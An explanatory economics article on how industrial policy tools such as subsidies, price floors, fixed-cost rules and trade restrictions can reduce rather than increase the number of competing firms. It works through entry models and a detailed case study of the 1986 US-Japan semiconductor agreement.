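# Why industrial policy can produce the opposite of the intended market structure

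## What does it mean for a policy to produce the opposite market structure?

Industrial policy is government action that aims to change which industries, firms or places produce something. Governments often use it to spread an industry over more firms or countries, but in some well-known cases the industry ended up in fewer hands or its firms competed less than before. For example, Japan and the United States signed an agreement on semiconductors in 1986 in the name of freer trade in chips. Richard Baldwin argued in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1990) that it had "exactly the opposite effect" because a minimum price forced producers to cut capacity, raised world prices and turned the market into a cartel. Estimating how common such results are first requires a definition of "opposite".

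### Industrial policy and its tools

Economists define industrial policy by the government's choice to favour some activities over others, though governments usually don't name the ones they disfavour. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a survey of the field, includes any government policy that explicitly aims to transform the structure of economic activity for some public goal. *New Industrial Policy* (Lashkaripour and Wu, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as a deliberate attempt to influence the composition of the economy. Both definitions concern what a country makes, not how many firms make it, so a government can get the industry it wanted without having had a view about who would own it.

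Industrial policy uses a variety of tools. A subsidy is money that the government gives to producers, and a tax credit lowers the tax bill of firms that do something the government wants, such as building a plant. A price floor is a minimum price that a government sets or guarantees. A tariff is a tax on imports, while an export control bans the sale of a product abroad or requires a licence to sell it there. In state purchasing, the government is the customer and can set rules about whom it buys from. It can also take an equity stake, which makes it part-owner of a company, or limit a market to firms that hold a licence.

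A government that lets two competitors merge, when competition law might have stopped them, chooses a market structure just as one that funds a company does. This is easy to overlook because no public money changes hands. The European Union is revising its merger guidelines and is due to finish by the end of 2026. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the EU's top competition official wants the guidelines to spell out how a gain in environmental "resilience" can help a deal win approval.

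Most of these tools come with conditions. Some restrict who can apply, such as a rule that only firms below a certain size may claim a subsidy. Others require a firm to make a particular investment or hire a target number of workers before it receives support. Two subsidies of the same amount can therefore change a market's structure in different directions, depending on who is eligible.

### Measuring concentration

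Market structure means how many firms supply a market, how large each is, and how easily others can enter. Concentration is a narrower idea: the degree to which a few firms, or a few countries, account for supply. The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one supplier's share in percent and n is the number of suppliers. The index runs from near 0, when there are very many small suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one. Four suppliers with 25% each give a score of 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one supplier has 70% and three have 10% each, the score is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, although the number of suppliers is the same.

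Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, explain that the index splits into one part for how few firms there are and another for how unequal they are in size. With four firms, the first part is 10,000 ÷ 4 = 2,500. In the lopsided market, the other 2,700 points come from unequal size. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the "numbers equivalent", the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. For the lopsided market that is about 1.9, so by this measure one large firm with three small rivals is slightly more concentrated than two equal firms.

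The US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal firms. The 1982 merger guidelines also used 1,800, but the 2010 guidelines used 2,500, as Adajar and colleagues record. The December 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold back to 1,800. They still shape enforcement, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), and The Global Legal Post reports that the agencies under the second Trump administration chose to keep them. A market of four equal firms has an HHI of 2,500, so it fell just short of "highly concentrated" under the 2010 guidelines but is highly concentrated under the current ones, even if nothing in the market has changed.

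A high HHI does not prove that firms can overcharge. The two are linked in the Cournot model, a textbook account of a few firms that sell an identical product, in which each chooses its output while taking the others' as given. In that model, the industry's profit before fixed costs (those a firm must pay whatever quantity it produces), as a share of revenue, equals the HHI, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the price elasticity of demand. That elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, this profit would be 12.5% of revenue in the market of four equal firms and 26% in the lopsided one. Adajar and colleagues warn that the link is unreliable where fixed costs are large and each further unit is cheap to produce. In such an industry, the price may be far above the cost of one more unit simply because the firm has a laboratory or a factory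 to pay off. Chips, medicines and AI models all fit that description to some degree.

The index also doesn't measure how easily new firms can enter. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000 whether a newcomer could set up in six months or would need ten years and a national laboratory. The score also depends on how one defines the market, because a firm with most of the sales of one type of memory chip may have a small share of all chip sales.

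### Firms, countries and owners

The HHI can measure concentration in any set of shares, including those of countries or firms. Albert Hirschman used a version of it in 1945 to study foreign trade. Orris Herfindahl, unaware of that work, devised it again in 1950 to study the American steel industry. A single policy can raise concentration among countries while lowering it among firms, or the reverse.

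Suppose firms A and B each have half of a market, and both produce only in country X. Country Y wants a plant of its own and offers a subsidy. Firm A has the know-how, so it takes the subsidy and sets up a new company, C, in country Y, keeping a controlling stake. Later, C supplies 30% of the market, while A's old plants and B's plants supply 35% each.

| Shares counted by | HHI before | HHI after |
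|---|---|---|
| Country of production | 10,000 | 5,800 |
| Company name | 5,000 | 3,350 |
| Controlling owner | 5,000 | 5,450 |

Production now takes place in two countries instead of one, and there are three suppliers by company name instead of two. But whoever controls A now controls 65% of supply, up from 50%. Anyone who says that a policy "concentrated" or "diversified" an industry therefore needs to say whether they measured shares by country, by company name or by who controls the companies. Many disputes about industrial policy arise because people are using different measures.

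### When is an outcome "the opposite"?

Whether a policy produced the opposite market structure depends on what the government said it wanted, whether that goal concerned firms or places, and what would have happened without the policy.

Stated aims are hard to pin down because governments seldom name a target number of firms and often want several things at once. The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan, reproduced in GATT's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (1986), opens with the two governments' wish to enhance free trade on the basis of market principles, but they also promise to avoid programmes that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity". *International Trade* (1987), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists three goals: freer trade, an end to dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), and access for American producers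 to the Japanese market. A cut in capacity is the opposite of the first goal but fairly consistent with the agreement's clause about capacity.

Baldwin's use of the free-trade clause as the yardstick is defensible, since both governments put it at the start of the agreement. His finding concerns a cartel, in which firms hold back output together. A cartel can form without any change in the number of firms or the HHI, so the agreement is a case of reduced competition but not necessarily of higher concentration.

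A policy that aims to change where goods are made should be judged by where production takes place. Juhász and colleagues describe one common reason for such aims. A country becomes more secure when it depends less on a foreign source of goods such as chips or rare earths, but no single buyer captures that benefit, so buyers will not pay for it without government intervention. One domestic producer could be enough to satisfy a government that reasons this way. If it pays the world's leading firm to build a factory at home, and the firm's world share then grows, the government has achieved its aim. The firm's larger share is a side effect, perhaps a harmful one, and would be a reversal only if the government had also promised more competition.

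The hardest question is what would have happened without the policy. Suppose an industry shrinks from ten firms to four during a decade of subsidies. If rising fixed costs would otherwise have left only two firms, the subsidies preserved two competitors. Comparing the number of firms before and after the policy cannot show whether the subsidies increased or reduced it.

Juhász and colleagues explain that the problem is hard to solve because governments choose industries for a mix of economic, political and administrative reasons that outsiders can observe only in part. Simple correlations look the same whether a government was developing the economy or rewarding its friends. More careful recent studies tend to find that industrial policy did shift resources in the intended direction, but most evaluations measure investment, exports and productivity rather than the number of firms.

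The effect on market structure is sometimes easier to see in single firms. The US Department of Energy gave loan support to both Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed, and Tesla, a carmaker that Juhász and colleagues say the help saved from failure. If they are right, the American car market has a large producer that it would otherwise lack. Someone who knew only about Solyndra would draw the opposite lesson about this kind of support.

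### Concentration by design

Some governments want a concentrated market. They favour one firm, a "national champion", as the country's leading producer, usually because they believe only a large firm can compete abroad. When the champion comes to dominate its home market, the policy has worked as planned, and critics who dislike the result are objecting to the policy's goal.

In June 1985, during the dispute that led to the 1986 agreement, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, petitioned the US government over Japanese practices. According to GAO's summary, the petition's charges included that Japan kept all but large, established electronics producers out of its chip industry and steered subsidies and research aid to the biggest of them. The association was an interested party, but if these allegations were accurate, concentration among Japanese chipmakers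 was intended and should not be counted as a policy backfiring.

A policy's effect on market structure can also differ between the national and world markets. Merging three small national firms into one raises concentration at home. But if the merged firm survives against a dominant foreign rival that would have driven all three out of business, the world market has one more supplier than it would have had without the merger.

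Many policies seek neither to increase concentration nor to reduce it, because their makers gave the matter no thought or had good reasons to disregard it. Lashkaripour and Wu's model includes an example. Firms with market power charge more than their costs and so sell too little. One textbook remedy is to subsidise their output. If the price is 25% above the cost of making one more unit, and the market has no other distortions, the best subsidy is 20% of the price, which brings what buyers pay back down to cost. Output rises as intended, and the same few firms remain in place with more revenue than before. Economists who judge the policy by welfare will approve of it, while those who worry about who controls the industry may not. It should not count as a reversal in either direction, because it did not aim to change market structure.

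### The growth of industrial policy since 2019

Governments now use industrial policy far more than they did a decade ago. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) counts the selective measures (those that treat domestic and foreign firms differently) recorded by Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade and industrial policy worldwide. The yearly total stayed around 1,100 from 2009 to 2019, rose to about 1,800 in 2020 and 2021, and reached nearly 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024. China, the United States and the European Union all contributed to the rise. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) also finds a structural break around 2020. Teneo's *The New Age of Industrial Policy* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 1,977. All three use Global Trade Alert's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement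 among independent counts would be.

A count of measures also gives a small grant the same weight as a programme worth billions, which may partly explain why specialists disagree about who uses industrial policy most. Juhász and colleagues judged that advanced economies use it more. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* reports the reverse, citing business subsidies in upper-middle-income economies that now average 4.2% of GDP, the highest on record.

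Governments' stated reasons for industrial policy have also changed. Between 2009 and 2016, about two-thirds of Chinese measures with a stated motive cited competitiveness, which was also the leading motive in the United States. In 2020–2022, more than a third of American measures with a stated motive cited national security or geopolitics, and the share rose further in the next two years. (For the years before 2023, a language model inferred the motives from the policy texts, so these shares are approximate.) Support has moved towards chokepoints, the steps in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and buyers cannot avoid. The share of American subsidy measures that went to strategic sectors rose from about a third in 2009–2016 to roughly three-quarters in 2020–2022. These security aims are mostly about where production happens and which governments can interrupt it, so a government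 may accept a single dominant firm if it is on its own soil or an ally's.

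## How can support for an industry leave it with fewer firms?

Even generous government support can leave an industry with fewer firms, because it changes both the cost of being in the market and each firm's costs relative to its rivals, which affect how many firms can survive. A small model of entry makes these effects easy to calculate. It assumes identical firms and open entry, so a fall in the number of firms does not depend on patents, lobbying or bad luck.

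### The entry model

Suppose several firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce, as in the Cournot model. The price is a − Q, where Q is total output and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to make. Every firm also pays a fixed cost of F each year, for example to run a laboratory.

A firm that sells one more unit gains the price minus c on that unit. The extra unit also lowers the price by 1 on the q units that the firm already sells, so the firm stops expanding when the price exceeds c by exactly q. Its yearly profit before the fixed cost is therefore q × q. New firms enter as long as that profit would exceed F, and each newcomer takes sales from the others. Entry stops when q² = F. Each firm then makes √F units, and the number of firms is

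n = (a − c)/√F − 1

With a − c = 100 and F = 100, nine firms sell 10 units each at a price 10 above unit cost, and the HHI is 1,111. In *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, Polo (2016) surveys many other models of competition among a few firms and finds that profit per firm also falls in them as more firms enter, so the number of firms falls when fixed costs rise and rises when the market grows.

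The table compares three policies with this starting point.

| Policy | Firms | Total sales | Price above c | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90 | 10 | 1,111 |
| Rule that raises the fixed cost to 400 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Subsidy of 20 a unit to one firm | 7 | 90 | 10 | 1,852 |
| Grant of 75 a year to every firm | 19 | 95 | 5 | 526 |

### A rule that raises fixed costs

Suppose the government requires a yearly safety test, which raises each firm's fixed cost from 100 to 400. The nine firms still earn 100 each before fixed costs, so each now loses 300 a year. Firms leave, and the remaining ones sell more at a higher price, until only four are left, selling 20 units each. The rule treats all firms alike, but it reduces their number because each needs more sales to pay for the test.

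The four survivors only break even, as the nine did before, so they have no reason to want the rule. An exemption for existing firms would give them one. Suppose newcomers must pay fixed costs of 400 while the nine incumbents still pay 100, and demand then grows fourfold. Without the rule, the market could support 19 firms. With it, a tenth firm would earn only about 331 before fixed costs, so it would stay out, and each incumbent would make a profit of 300 a year.

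The same rule may also be easier for large firms to comply with than for small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can handle the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm overall, and the model leaves out any benefits of the safety test.

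In *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) study markets where the same investors hold stakes in several firms that could enter. They find that shared ownership usually reduces entry and makes it fall more when entry costs rise.

### A subsidy to one firm

If the fixed cost returns to 100 and one of the nine firms receives 20 for each unit it sells, that firm expands from 10 units to 28 and the price falls by 2. Each of the other eight now sells 8 units and earns 64 before fixed costs, which is less than its fixed cost of 100. Two of them leave. The price then returns to its old level, the six remaining rivals break even again at 10 units each, and the favoured firm sells 30, a third of the market.

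The government has paid 600 a year, and buyers pay the same price as before. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, prove that the price stays the same in a broad class of markets. As long as the last firm to enter is of the same kind before and after the subsidy, total output can't change, because only one level of total output lets that firm break even. The favoured firm's extra sales displace other firms' sales one for one. If potential entrants differ in their fixed costs, the price falls somewhat, but the number of firms still shrinks.

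If the same firm received 600 a year as a lump sum, it would have no reason to make more than 10 units, and all nine firms would stay. A per-unit subsidy pushes rivals out because it gives the favoured firm a reason to produce more.

In the model, the subsidy even raises total welfare. The favoured firm gains 800 a year in profit, which exceeds the subsidy's cost of 600, because the industry no longer pays two sets of fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, explain that free entry tends to bring in too many firms when products are identical, because a newcomer counts the sales it takes from others as a gain, although society gains nothing from the switch. In the model, the ninth firm sells 10 units but raises total output by only about 1, at a fixed cost of 100. Four firms would give the largest combined benefit to buyers and producers. A government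 that wants nine suppliers, or 19, therefore needs another reason, such as security of supply, variety or fear of concentrated power.

### A grant to every firm

If the government pays every firm 75 a year towards its fixed cost of 100, a firm can break even by selling 5 units. The market then has room for 19 firms, and the price falls to 5 above unit cost. Market structure moves in the intended direction, but the grants cost 1,425 a year and buyers gain only about 463.

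When the grants end, 19 firms each earn 25 a year and pay 100. Ten have to leave, which returns the industry to nine. Someone who compared the last year of the programme with the year after would see the number of firms fall by about half, although the policy had done no lasting harm to competition.

How quickly firms leave after the support ends depends on the kind of fixed cost. When the cost is a laboratory's wages, which recur every year, firms leave soon. But a firm that has already built a factory can keep running it as long as the price exceeds the cost of making each unit, so the extra firms may last until their equipment wears out.

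Some of the ten firms will sell themselves to a rival rather than close. In the model, a merger between two of nine firms leaves eight, each earning a small profit, and a new firm soon enters, bringing the number back to nine. Anderson and colleagues show that, under free entry, mergers that save no costs don't reduce buyers' welfare in the long run. But if new firms can't readily acquire the know-how they need, nobody replaces the firm that sold out.

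Price floors can also sustain the number of firms. If the government keeps the price 20 above unit cost and the firms share sales equally, the market can support 16 firms. Buyers then have more suppliers than the original nine, but they pay 10 more per unit.

### Learning makes an early lead last longer

The entry model treats unit cost as fixed, but in many industries it falls as a firm gains experience. Economists call the relation between a firm's unit cost and its total past output a learning curve. The effect is strong in chipmaking, where as much as 90% of output may be faulty early in a chip's life, and the share can later drop below 10%.

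Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning by doing in the production of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip. They used quarterly shipments of seven generations of chips from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. Unit cost fell by about 20% on average each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from one more chip made by another company, whether that company was in the same country or abroad. Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

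These estimates show how a temporary subsidy could have lasting effects. Suppose the product is new when the government starts to subsidise one firm, which then makes 30 units a year while each rival makes 10. If firms learned only from their own output, the favoured firm's unit cost would end up 30% below its rivals'. If they also learn from each other at the rate Irwin and Klenow found, the gap is about 10.5%. When the subsidy ends and the rivals' unit cost is, say, 50, the favoured firm can produce for about 45. It then sells roughly 15 units for every 10 that each rival sells, which gives it about 17% of the market, compared with a third under the subsidy and 11% at the start.

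Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that chipmakers compete as in the Cournot model. When they allowed for costs also falling over time regardless of experience, the estimated learning rate for one generation, the one-megabit chip, dropped from about 18% to about 1%. For that chip, the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of time.

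The more important limit on an early lead is that experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered with the 64K chip, while five left. Because a generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry may be short-lived. An early lead should therefore last longest where the product changes slowly or know-how carries over to the next product.

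A steep learning curve also limits how many firms can coexist. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, simulated the market for the 16K memory chip. Under Cournot competition, with a learning curve from a US government study, only two firms could have broken even, but nine firms each had more than 5% of world production. To match this, they had to assume that firms competed much less aggressively than Cournot competition implies. They were uneasy about that assumption and suggested that learning might depend partly on elapsed time, which would leave room for more firms.

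### Why a larger market need not hold more firms

Governments often support an industry by buying from it. In the entry model, this raises the number of firms from 9 to 19 if demand grows fourfold and the fixed cost stays at 100. The British economist John Sutton showed why this may fail when firms can win customers by spending more on research or advertising. A larger market makes it more valuable to have the best product, so each firm spends more trying to have it, and the fixed cost grows with the market.

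Polo works through a simple version with a fixed price, in which firms compete only through advertising. The same algebra applies to research that makes a product more attractive. Each firm's share of sales is its spending raised to the power γ, divided by the sum of the same figure for all firms. A high γ means that customers respond strongly to differences in spending. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market expands. If γ is above 1, the number of firms never exceeds γ/(γ − 1), however large the market becomes.

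When γ = 1.5, the limit is three firms. If the industry's yearly earnings before fixed costs are 10 times what one firm must pay just to enter, the formula gives room for about 2.1 firms. That number rises to 2.8 if the market grows tenfold, and to 2.98 if it grows tenfold again. Without the spending race, the same three markets would hold 10, 100 and 1,000 firms.

Research subsidies don't increase the number of firms in this version either. If the government pays half of every firm's research bill, each firm doubles its research while spending the same amount of its own money, and the number of firms doesn't change. The extra research may still be what the government wanted.

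Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, not an exact number of firms. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews fifteen years of work on this "bounds approach" to explaining why some industries are more concentrated than others. The minimum can be low even where firms do a lot of research, if different lines of research lead to products for different groups of customers. A firm that leads in one line then gains little in the others. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, a survey chapter, draws on Sutton's work to argue that market structure and innovation determine each other, which limits what merger control can achieve.

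### Who gets the support

The example of a subsidy to one firm did not specify which firm would get it. The favoured firm gains 800 a year, so a firm could justify spending nearly that much to win the subsidy. Opponents have less at stake. Rivals each lose 36 a year until two of them leave, after which the survivors break even as before. Buyers pay the same price. Taxpayers lose 600 in total, but each of them loses very little.

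In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation, which is designed and operated mainly for their benefit. People now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase. In Stigler's account, businesses obtain rules from government much as they would buy any other product, and they can use those rules to keep out potential competitors. If so, established firms may welcome a costly test or licence, especially one that exempts them.

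An essay in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, praises the contributions of Stigler's article but argues that its most famous line, about who acquires regulation, is overstated. Peltzman also defends a less absolute version of the theory. The American drug rules and banking reforms he discusses were meant to improve safety but still favoured large firms, so a rule that helps incumbents is weak evidence that incumbents wrote it.

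Officials can also favour incumbents without any lobbying. They have to justify their choices before they know the results, and it is easier to justify choosing a firm that has already built a similar plant. Programmes that pay half the cost of a project reach only firms that can raise the other half. Long application forms favour companies with staff who know how to complete them. Choosing an experienced firm is often reasonable, since it may be more likely to deliver. But if the subsidy lowers the winner's costs and adds to its experience, that firm will look even stronger in the next round.

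Eligibility rules can offset this. Reserving money for new firms increases the number of potential suppliers but sacrifices some reliability. Whether those suppliers survive depends on what happens when the money ends.

### Restrictions and the firms outside them

Import barriers, export controls and limits on particular producers also change who can compete. Suppose that four of the nine firms are in one country, and that a restriction raises their unit cost by 10. Those four leave because they can no longer cover their fixed costs. The other five each sell about 17 units and make a yearly profit of about 178. If entry is open, that profit attracts four new firms from countries outside the restriction, and the industry returns to nine firms and the old price. If steep learning or heavy research spending keeps newcomers out, five firms remain and the HHI is 2,000.

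Closing a border can instead increase the total number of firms. Suppose two countries each have the demand assumed so far. If they trade freely, 13 firms can serve both. If each bars the other's products, nine firms survive in each country, for a total of 18, but buyers in each country have fewer suppliers and pay more.

Baldwin and Krugman's simulation of the 16K chip market also includes learning, which lowers a firm's costs as it produces more. In their account of the actual market, six American and three Japanese firms made the chip, while Japan's home market was partly closed to imports. Guaranteed sales at home gave the Japanese firms enough volume to lower their costs and then to export. In the simulation, if Japan had opened its market, no Japanese firm could have covered its costs, and seven American firms would have supplied both countries. If both countries had blocked imports,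 there would have been 12 firms, and a chip would have sold for $2.19 in Japan, compared with $1.37 under free trade.

By this account, closing the Japanese market spread production across more firms and to another country, though Japan lost more than it gained. In a study they called preliminary, Baldwin and Krugman inferred the size of the trade barrier from the low American share of Japanese sales. The same logic applies to export controls, which leave the foreign market to local producers and firms in third countries. Those firms may gain the experience to compete elsewhere.

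### Evidence that would tell the mechanisms apart

Nearly all of these mechanisms can reduce the number of firms, so a count of firms can't show which one was responsible. They differ in how prices change, which firms leave, and when.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed costs | Small firms leave after the rule starts, and prices rise | Entry falls just as much in similar markets without the rule |
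| Subsidy to some firms | Unsubsidised rivals lose sales while total output barely changes | Rivals' sales hold steady |
| End of temporary support | Exits and mergers cluster soon after payments stop | Firms leave while payments continue |
| Learning | The early leader has lower unit costs, and the gap outlasts the subsidy | Latecomers reach the same costs with far less output |
| Research race | Research per firm grows with the market, but the number of firms does not | New firms enter as the market grows |
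| Selection of incumbents | Established applicants win more often than equally strong new ones | Success depends only on the quality of the project |
| Protected markets | New producers sell first in the closed market and export later | Their growth began before the restriction |

Prices are especially useful for distinguishing the costly rule from the subsidy to one firm, because in the model both reduce the number of firms but only the rule raises the product's price. Timing helps to identify a temporary grant if the researcher has data from before the grant began. If the number of firms rose from nine to 19 and then returned to nine, the grant changed little in the long run. A fall from 19 to five would mean that something else was also happening, such as a rise in research costs or a lasting cost advantage for the firms that expanded first.

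Selection is harder to study because governments rarely publish the names and scores of unsuccessful applicants. With those records, researchers could compare firms that narrowly won support with firms that narrowly missed it, and see which survived, grew or bought their rivals.

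## What did trade deals and subsidies do to the chip industry?

Governments have used most of the tools of industrial policy on chips, including joint research, price floors, purchasing targets, sanctions, grants and share purchases. The United States and Japan signed their 1986 trade agreement after American firms had already lost most of the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of world DRAM sales fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%.

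Measured by country, the market was about as concentrated in 1986 as in 1978, with an HHI a little over 6,000 compared with a little under 6,000, but the leading country had changed. Six large electronics companies held most of Japan's share, so concentration by firm was much lower. *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (Flamm 1993) calculates the index by firm for each generation of DRAM and finds that it usually settled near 1,000 once most producers had entered.

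Economists disagree about why Japan did so well. The Japanese government sponsored joint research among its chipmakers in the late 1970s, and the economist Kenneth Flamm credits such projects with making them fully competitive in DRAM. Irwin thinks American accounts greatly exaggerated the government's role. He stresses that Japan's consumer electronics firms bought many chips from domestic producers, and that close ties to banks helped those producers survive slumps.

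### The dumping cases

In the slump of 1985, American shipments of microcomputers, which had risen fivefold in three years, fell by 8%, and the memory-chip market shrank by 60%. Every American firm that sold DRAMs on the open market gave them up except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho. Japanese firms also lost money and laid off workers. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) cites a government estimate that weaker demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue that year and lost market share caused the rest.

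Micron filed a dumping complaint in June 1985. Dumping traditionally means selling abroad for less than at home, but Micron acknowledged in its petition that Japanese chips might cost slightly more in the United States than in Japan. It relied instead on a newer definition in American law, under which a firm also dumps if its price doesn't cover the full cost of production plus an 8% profit. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor then filed a complaint about EPROMs, another type of memory chip, which keeps its data when the power is off. In December the US Commerce Department opened its own case on the newer generations of DRAM.

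The department's preliminary findings were that the fair value of the newer Japanese DRAMs was about 40% above their American price on average, and that the fair value of some EPROMs was as much as 188% above theirs. These figures were weak evidence that the firms were losing money. In the case on older DRAMs, the one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable profit data had made a profit of more than 8%. But the findings meant that high duties would soon take effect, which gave Japan a strong reason to settle.

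### Floors, a target and sanctions

American and Japanese negotiators reached a deal on July 30, 1986. Japanese companies would report their costs, and each quarter the Commerce Department would calculate a minimum American price for each company's chips. Japan also promised to monitor prices in other countries, where American firms feared that unsold chips would end up. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, up from 8.5% at the time.

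The department based its first price floors on old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips remained cheaper in Asia, so traders flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border. Irwin reports that a car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, for which the total price difference was at least $40,000.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, now had to raise prices but had no legal power over how much firms produced. It used forecasts to tell companies how much to make, and it could delay the export licences of those that ignored them. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in DRAM output. The American industry's trade body objected that MITI was creating artificial shortages, although the trade body had asked for higher prices and offered no other way to get them.

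In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, including computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress towards the 20% target. Japanese firms then followed MITI's instructions more closely. By November Washington had lifted the tariffs related to dumping, but it kept the others until 1991.

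### How the floor restricted capacity

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because it ignored the learning curve. To illustrate, suppose a chip costs $6 to make in the first half of its life and $2 in the second, once factories have learned to make fewer faulty ones. Firms build their factories at the start and run them at full capacity, and demand is the same in both halves. Competing firms will add capacity until the price falls to $4, losing $2 on each early chip and making it back on each later one.

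If a government bans sales below current cost, the early price must be at least $6. Buyers want fewer chips at that price, so the industry builds less capacity. That also limits supply in the second half, when the price stays at $6 but the cost falls to $2. Producers then earn $4 on each chip. A late entrant can't push the price down, because its own first chips would cost $6.

The price floor also creates a problem at the start, when sales are limited and every firm wants a larger share because early sales bring experience and later profit. Something has to determine which firms hold back. MITI's production forecasts did this, which is why a price floor could lead to a cartel.

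Baldwin concludes that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, and puts the Japanese share of the market at about 90%. That is at the top of the range of estimates. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances, and Japan dominates* also gives 90%, as Japan's peak share of world production in the 1980s, while Irwin gives 75% of sales in 1986. The floor did not apply to sales inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign rivals.

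Flamm simulated pricing for the one-megabit DRAM, using realistic costs and assuming that no firm was trying to drive out another. Under his preferred assumption about learning, the price was below full average cost for roughly the first third of the chip's life, but below the cost of making one more chip for only the first 3%. A price floor based on average cost would therefore forbid ordinary competitive pricing for a long time. A floor based on the cost of one more chip would interfere much less, though Flamm cautioned that this could change with other cost figures.

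### Who gained from higher prices

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although chip prices usually fall quickly with age. Irwin attributes most of the increase to booming computer sales and MITI's production cuts, which by then had also discouraged investment in new capacity. Long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed. Market analysts estimated that Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit chips in 1988.

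From 1989, MITI intervened less, but American prices stayed well above the official floors. Firms were free to charge less, so the floors can't directly explain this. Irwin takes the high prices as a sign that the agreement had taught Japanese producers to restrain output together. Flamm reached a similar conclusion in his 1996 book, *Mismanaged Trade*. According to *Flawed Policy*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he found large differences in spot prices between North America, Europe and Asia, and traced them to investment cuts that MITI and later the industry itself had organised.

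Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, also found evidence of collusion on the one-megabit chip but a smaller gain from it. Japanese prices were far above the level that learning alone would justify but, on average, below the cost of making one more chip, which is hard to reconcile with $1.2 billion in profit in a single year. Neither the costs nor the profit was measured directly. Park inferred the costs from the behaviour of non-Japanese firms, and the profit figure came from market analysts.

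American chip buyers paid for much of this. Irwin cites a rough calculation that they lost $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers gained $260 million. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports Flamm's estimate that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer.

Higher prices did not bring American firms back to DRAM. In 1989 several chip and computer companies planned a joint producer called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few investors and buyers would commit to it. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had never left, gained the most among American firms. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

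### The 1991 revision and the 20% target

American computer makers had not organised against the agreement in 1986, but after chip prices rose, the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group to oppose the price floors. The US trade office told them and the chipmakers to settle their differences. The June 1991 agreement dropped the floors and moved the 20% target from the secret letter into the main text, with a deadline of the end of 1992. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 2015) describes a shift in emphasis from dumping to market access and relationships between buyers and sellers.

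Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. It fell to about 18% in mid-1993 but later exceeded 29%, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*. The foundation credits cooperation between American and Japanese companies for the increase. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American presence in Japan probably both contributed.

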